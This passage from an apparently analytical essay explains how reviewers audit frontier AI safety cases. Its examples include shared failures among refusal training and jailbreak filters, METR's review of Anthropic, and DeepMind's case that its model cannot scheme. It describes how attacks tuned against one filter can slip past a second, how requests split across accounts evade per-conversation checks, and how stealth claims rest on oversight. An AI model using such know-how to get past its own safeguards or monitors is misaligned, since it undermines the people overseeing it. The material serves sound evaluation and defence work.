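- METR's access was good enough to draw out the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

If any of these had been false, METR might have misread accurate test results. A reviewer of the chat model could write a similar list and ask, for instance, whether any business customer has a version without the filters.

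### Supposing that assumptions are false

For an argument with 20 assumptions, checking each assumption alone and every pair takes 210 checks, 190 of them for pairs. At ten minutes each, they would take 35 hours, much less than the four person-months that the external review of DeepMind's case took. The reviewer can also skip any pair containing an assumption whose failure alone is already known to defeat the argument. If there are five such assumptions, only 105 pairs remain. Checking every group of three would add up to 1,140 more checks, so the reviewer has to be selective about which groups larger than pairs to check.

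The reviewer also needs to define what counts as a false assumption. If the prompt filter misses 6% of attempts instead of 5%, the developer's total barely changes. Even if all three miss rates doubled to 10%, the total would only just reach the threshold of 0.1%. But if a filter is useless, the other two safeguards let through 0.25% of attempts, which is too many. The safeguards are backups for one another on any one attempt, as the developer thought, but at this threshold the claim holds only if all three work.

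With a threshold of 1%, the same system has a different structure. It still meets the threshold if any one safeguard fails, but not if two fail, because the remaining one would let through 5%. A reviewer who tested assumptions only one at a time would find nothing wrong with the safeguards. Testing them in pairs would reveal three breaking sets, one for each pair of safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues' draft safety case for a robotics company combines DeepMind's inability argument with new arguments about oversight and other controls. They list 18 defeaters and note that many would defeat a case that rested on the inability argument alone, but matter less here because this case relies mainly on controls. They conclude that a later version should drop the inability argument. If they had only counted defeaters, they might have concluded that the whole case was hopeless.

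Assurance 2.0 has a strict rule that withdraws support from every claim above a defeated one. Applying the rule shows that the argument as written needs repair, but not whether what remains would be enough, so it can't replace this step.

Developers can do some of this work themselves. Anthropic, for example, lists load-bearing claims, though the list covers single assumptions and not pairs. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that reviewers decide which parts of an argument are weakest before reading the developer's view.

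When there are too many doubts to investigate, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking them by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would make the logic unsound, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. In the chat model's case, the doubt about independence should come first. It could raise the developer's figure up to 400-fold, it is quite likely to be right, and the developer can investigate it with data from ordinary tests. The possible theft of the weights could weaken the argument as much, but a reviewer would need much longer to assess the company's security.

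### Making each line stand alone

A reviewer can test whether a line of argument is sufficient by rewriting the case with every other line deleted. If the reviewer has to put something back to reach the conclusion, it is an assumption the lines share, or the remaining line was not sufficient. In the example, each safeguard alone lets through 5% of attempts, which is 50 times the threshold, so none of them is a sufficient line.

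Barrett and colleagues found a hidden dependence of this kind when they tried to reuse DeepMind's inability argument. The argument's claim about stealth depends on human oversight, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's oversight. They therefore suggest that the inability argument was really a control argument. They think a true inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, probably won't be possible for the most capable models.

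### Tracing each line to its sources

Next, the reviewer of the chat model asks where each safeguard and each miss rate came from.

| | Refusal training | Prompt filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | the chat model | a small model | the same small model |
| Tests used for tuning | attempts written by staff | a public collection of jailbreaks | the same collection |
| What it examines | one conversation | one conversation | one conversation |
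| Who scored the tests | the safety team | the safety team | the safety team |

The first two rows show that the filters have a lot in common. A phrasing that confuses the small model could get past both, and so could any kind of attack missing from the public collection. The last two rows concern all three safeguards. Somebody who spreads a request over several accounts might get past all of them, because each checks only one conversation at a time. If the safety team's scoring was too generous, all three miss rates are too low.

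The reviewer can then recalculate:

| Assumption about the misses | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| All three safeguards miss independently | 0.0125% |
| The two filters always miss the same attempts | 0.25% |
| All three always miss the same attempts | 5% |

Only the first result meets the threshold. The true figure is probably somewhere between the first two, since filters that share a model will still differ a little. If refusal training is independent of the filters, the output filter must catch at least 60% of what the prompt filter misses to meet the threshold. Even a 1% chance of the worst case, in which all three safeguards always fail together, adds 0.05 percentage points to the expected share, four times the developer's entire estimate.

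Tracing revealed similar problems in Barrett and colleagues' draft. One defeater on their list is that the claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same evaluation method. Another concerns a claim that four properties of the controls are "jointly sufficient", which requires that those properties have no failure in common. Barrett and colleagues rate both defeaters as highly severe, and both are still open. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise thought its stealth tests were less independent than one would expect from their number.

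The trace should include people as well as models and data. If one manager approved every test, or one AI model scored them all, the tests share a source even if they have nothing else in common. Research on shared errors gives little reason to think that replacing the AI scorer with one from a different company would solve the problem.

### Testing safeguards separately and together

A developer that claims its safeguards are redundant can test the claim. In ordinary use, once one safeguard blocks an attempt, the developer can't see whether the others would have blocked it too. The test therefore has to record whether each of the three safeguards would block each attempt, without letting any of them do so. To test the output filter, the developer needs a version of the chat model without refusal training, because the normal model would produce few harmful answers for the filter to check.

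Suppose the developer runs 10,000 attempts this way and each safeguard misses 500. If the filters were independent, about 25 attempts would get past both. Instead, 400 do, and refusal training misses 20 of those. So 0.2% of attempts get through, which is 16 times the developer's claim and twice the threshold. Checking the separate miss rates would not have revealed the problem, because each rate was correct.

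Switching off one safeguard at a time is a cruder check. If all three safeguards are independent, switching off the output filter should raise the share of attempts that get through 20-fold. If the two filters always miss the same attempts, the share will stay the same.

Red teams can look for shared weaknesses more directly by developing attacks against the prompt filter alone and then trying the successful ones on the output filter. If the output filter misses 80% of these attacks, compared with 5% of ordinary attempts, a determined attacker who defeats the prompt filter will usually get past both. Finally, red teams should attack the complete system, because real attackers will adapt to whatever blocks them.

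A developer can avoid most of the testing by assuming that the safeguards fail independently and multiplying their miss rates. A few hundred attempts are enough for a rough estimate of a 5% miss rate. To show directly, with 99% confidence, that no more than 0.0125% of attempts get past the whole system, the developer would need about 37,000 independent attempts without a single success.

The tests also have to match what the safeguards are for. During the 2025 review, METR considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of AI misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers because the monitors were meant to detect different kinds of behaviour. METR recommended testing them on models that researchers had deliberately made misbehave, or on real incidents that people had identified.

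The developer also should not use the same examples for tuning and testing. In the 2026 review, METR recommended reserving some methods of assessing alignment that nobody could tune a model against. The chat model's developer could likewise reserve a collection of attacks and keep it from the teams working on any of the three safeguards.

### What an audit can miss

The procedure tests only the assumptions on the list. At the end of the external review of DeepMind's case, the reviewers went back to their first impressions and found several significant points they had never developed. One was that the case treats the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.

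Two reviewers who list an argument's assumptions separately can estimate how many they have both missed. If one finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the second reviewer found half of what the first one found. The second reviewer therefore probably found about half of all the assumptions, which suggests a total of 30. Together, the two found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The reviewers' estimate will be too low if they tend to overlook the same subtle assumptions, which is likely if they have the same training.

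Outsiders with different goals may notice different things. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental missile launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Secret evidence is a different problem, because the reader knows that something is missing. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report and marked where each had been. METR read them and judged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding. METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and dropped or softened some of its objections because of private answers that are not in Anthropic's report. The public can see that METR was satisfied on those points but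 can't check why.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that a developer who withholds evidence should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. An outside reader could then at least add the assumption to the list, note that someone else has checked it, and see what would follow if it were false.

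Much also depends on the developer's honesty. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models, and it could not publish the checklist answers.

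Honest answers can be wrong too, as when Anthropic had to revise its answer about pressure on the model's written reasoning. Several checklist items cover only problems the developer knows about, so a developer who has never looked for any can truthfully answer no. The reviewer should also ask what the developer did to look for problems.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Flaws in safety arguments are common enough to be worth looking for. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight found logical fallacies at a significant rate in three industrial safety cases. Much less evidence exists on how many of these fallacies a typical reviewer would catch, and most of it comes from related tasks.

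In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that an AI model had written for two safety cases. The cases covered a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement.

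Agreement was lowest on the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters. The experts gave the same score to 42 out of 75, about what chance would produce. Comparing agreement with chance can make it look worse than it is when most items get the same score, as they did here. The experts were also grading other people's objections, not searching for flaws. But if two experts can't agree on whether an objection is well founded, they may also disagree about whether an argument still holds once the objection is accepted.

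At least one of the AI's objections concerned the kind of flaw that a structural audit is meant to find. The collider's safety case relied entirely on one system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. The experts gave the objection full marks for identifying the flaw and its location, but found the explanation generic.

Reviewers of statistical analyses have similar trouble. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training judged whether data analyses contained major errors, and they agreed only weakly. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses.

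People seem to do better with short, self-contained arguments. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), researchers hid eight known fallacies among 72 other arguments. Two of the three human judges caught seven, and the third caught six. On a different part of the task, an automated classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 53 arguments that people had confirmed were valid. A reviewer using such a tool would spend much of the time dismissing false alarms.

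A safety case is much harder to review than a short argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may comment on its presentation instead. Yu and colleagues had four AI models review safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, cars and computing. The models were helpful assistants, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to use. All four are now well behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence about what current AI can do.

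Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a related kind of judgment by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing. Models may be better at finding flaws in arguments than at choosing promising proposals, because a flaw, once found, is easier to check.

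The direct test would be to plant flaws in an AI safety case and count how many reviewers find them, but none of these studies did this. A useful version would include structural flaws, such as two lines of argument that appear independent but rely on the same test. The closest evidence comes from DeepMind's external reviewers. In their first independent readings, they together raised many of the concerns that the later analysis developed, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more of them. This suggests using several experienced reviewers who read the case separately before they discuss it.

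Two reviewers doing a structural audit can compare their answers to each of the 210 checks. If they disagree about whether the argument still holds, they may have different thresholds in mind, or one may be relying on an assumption that the other has not listed.

### What the law requires

For now, outside reviewers depend largely on the developer's permission. METR saw the full versions of Anthropic's reports because Anthropic chose to share them under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's policy now provides for external review, but Anthropic can change that policy.

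American states have begun to impose duties on developers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to contradict a developer's answers to a checklist. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

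None of these requires a company to disclose what a safety argument depends on. A framework describes how a company will assess and manage risk in general. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its framework without noticing that the company's conclusion about a particular model rests on a single test. The Illinois audits will be much more useful for this purpose if auditors examine the arguments as well as the company's compliance.

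Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the chapter on safety and security agree to give regulators a report on each model that poses the most serious risks. The report has to justify accepting those risks and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a list of single points of failure, but signing is voluntary and companies don't have to publish the full report.

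Other industries have a more established practice. Barrett and colleagues cite standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways under which the supplier of a safety-related component states the conditions in which its safety claims hold and what the buyer must do to keep them true. They recommend that frontier developers supply the same information with their models. A company building on the chat model in the example would then learn that the claim about misuse depends on both filters being switched on, and that it must replace any filter it removes with another safeguard.
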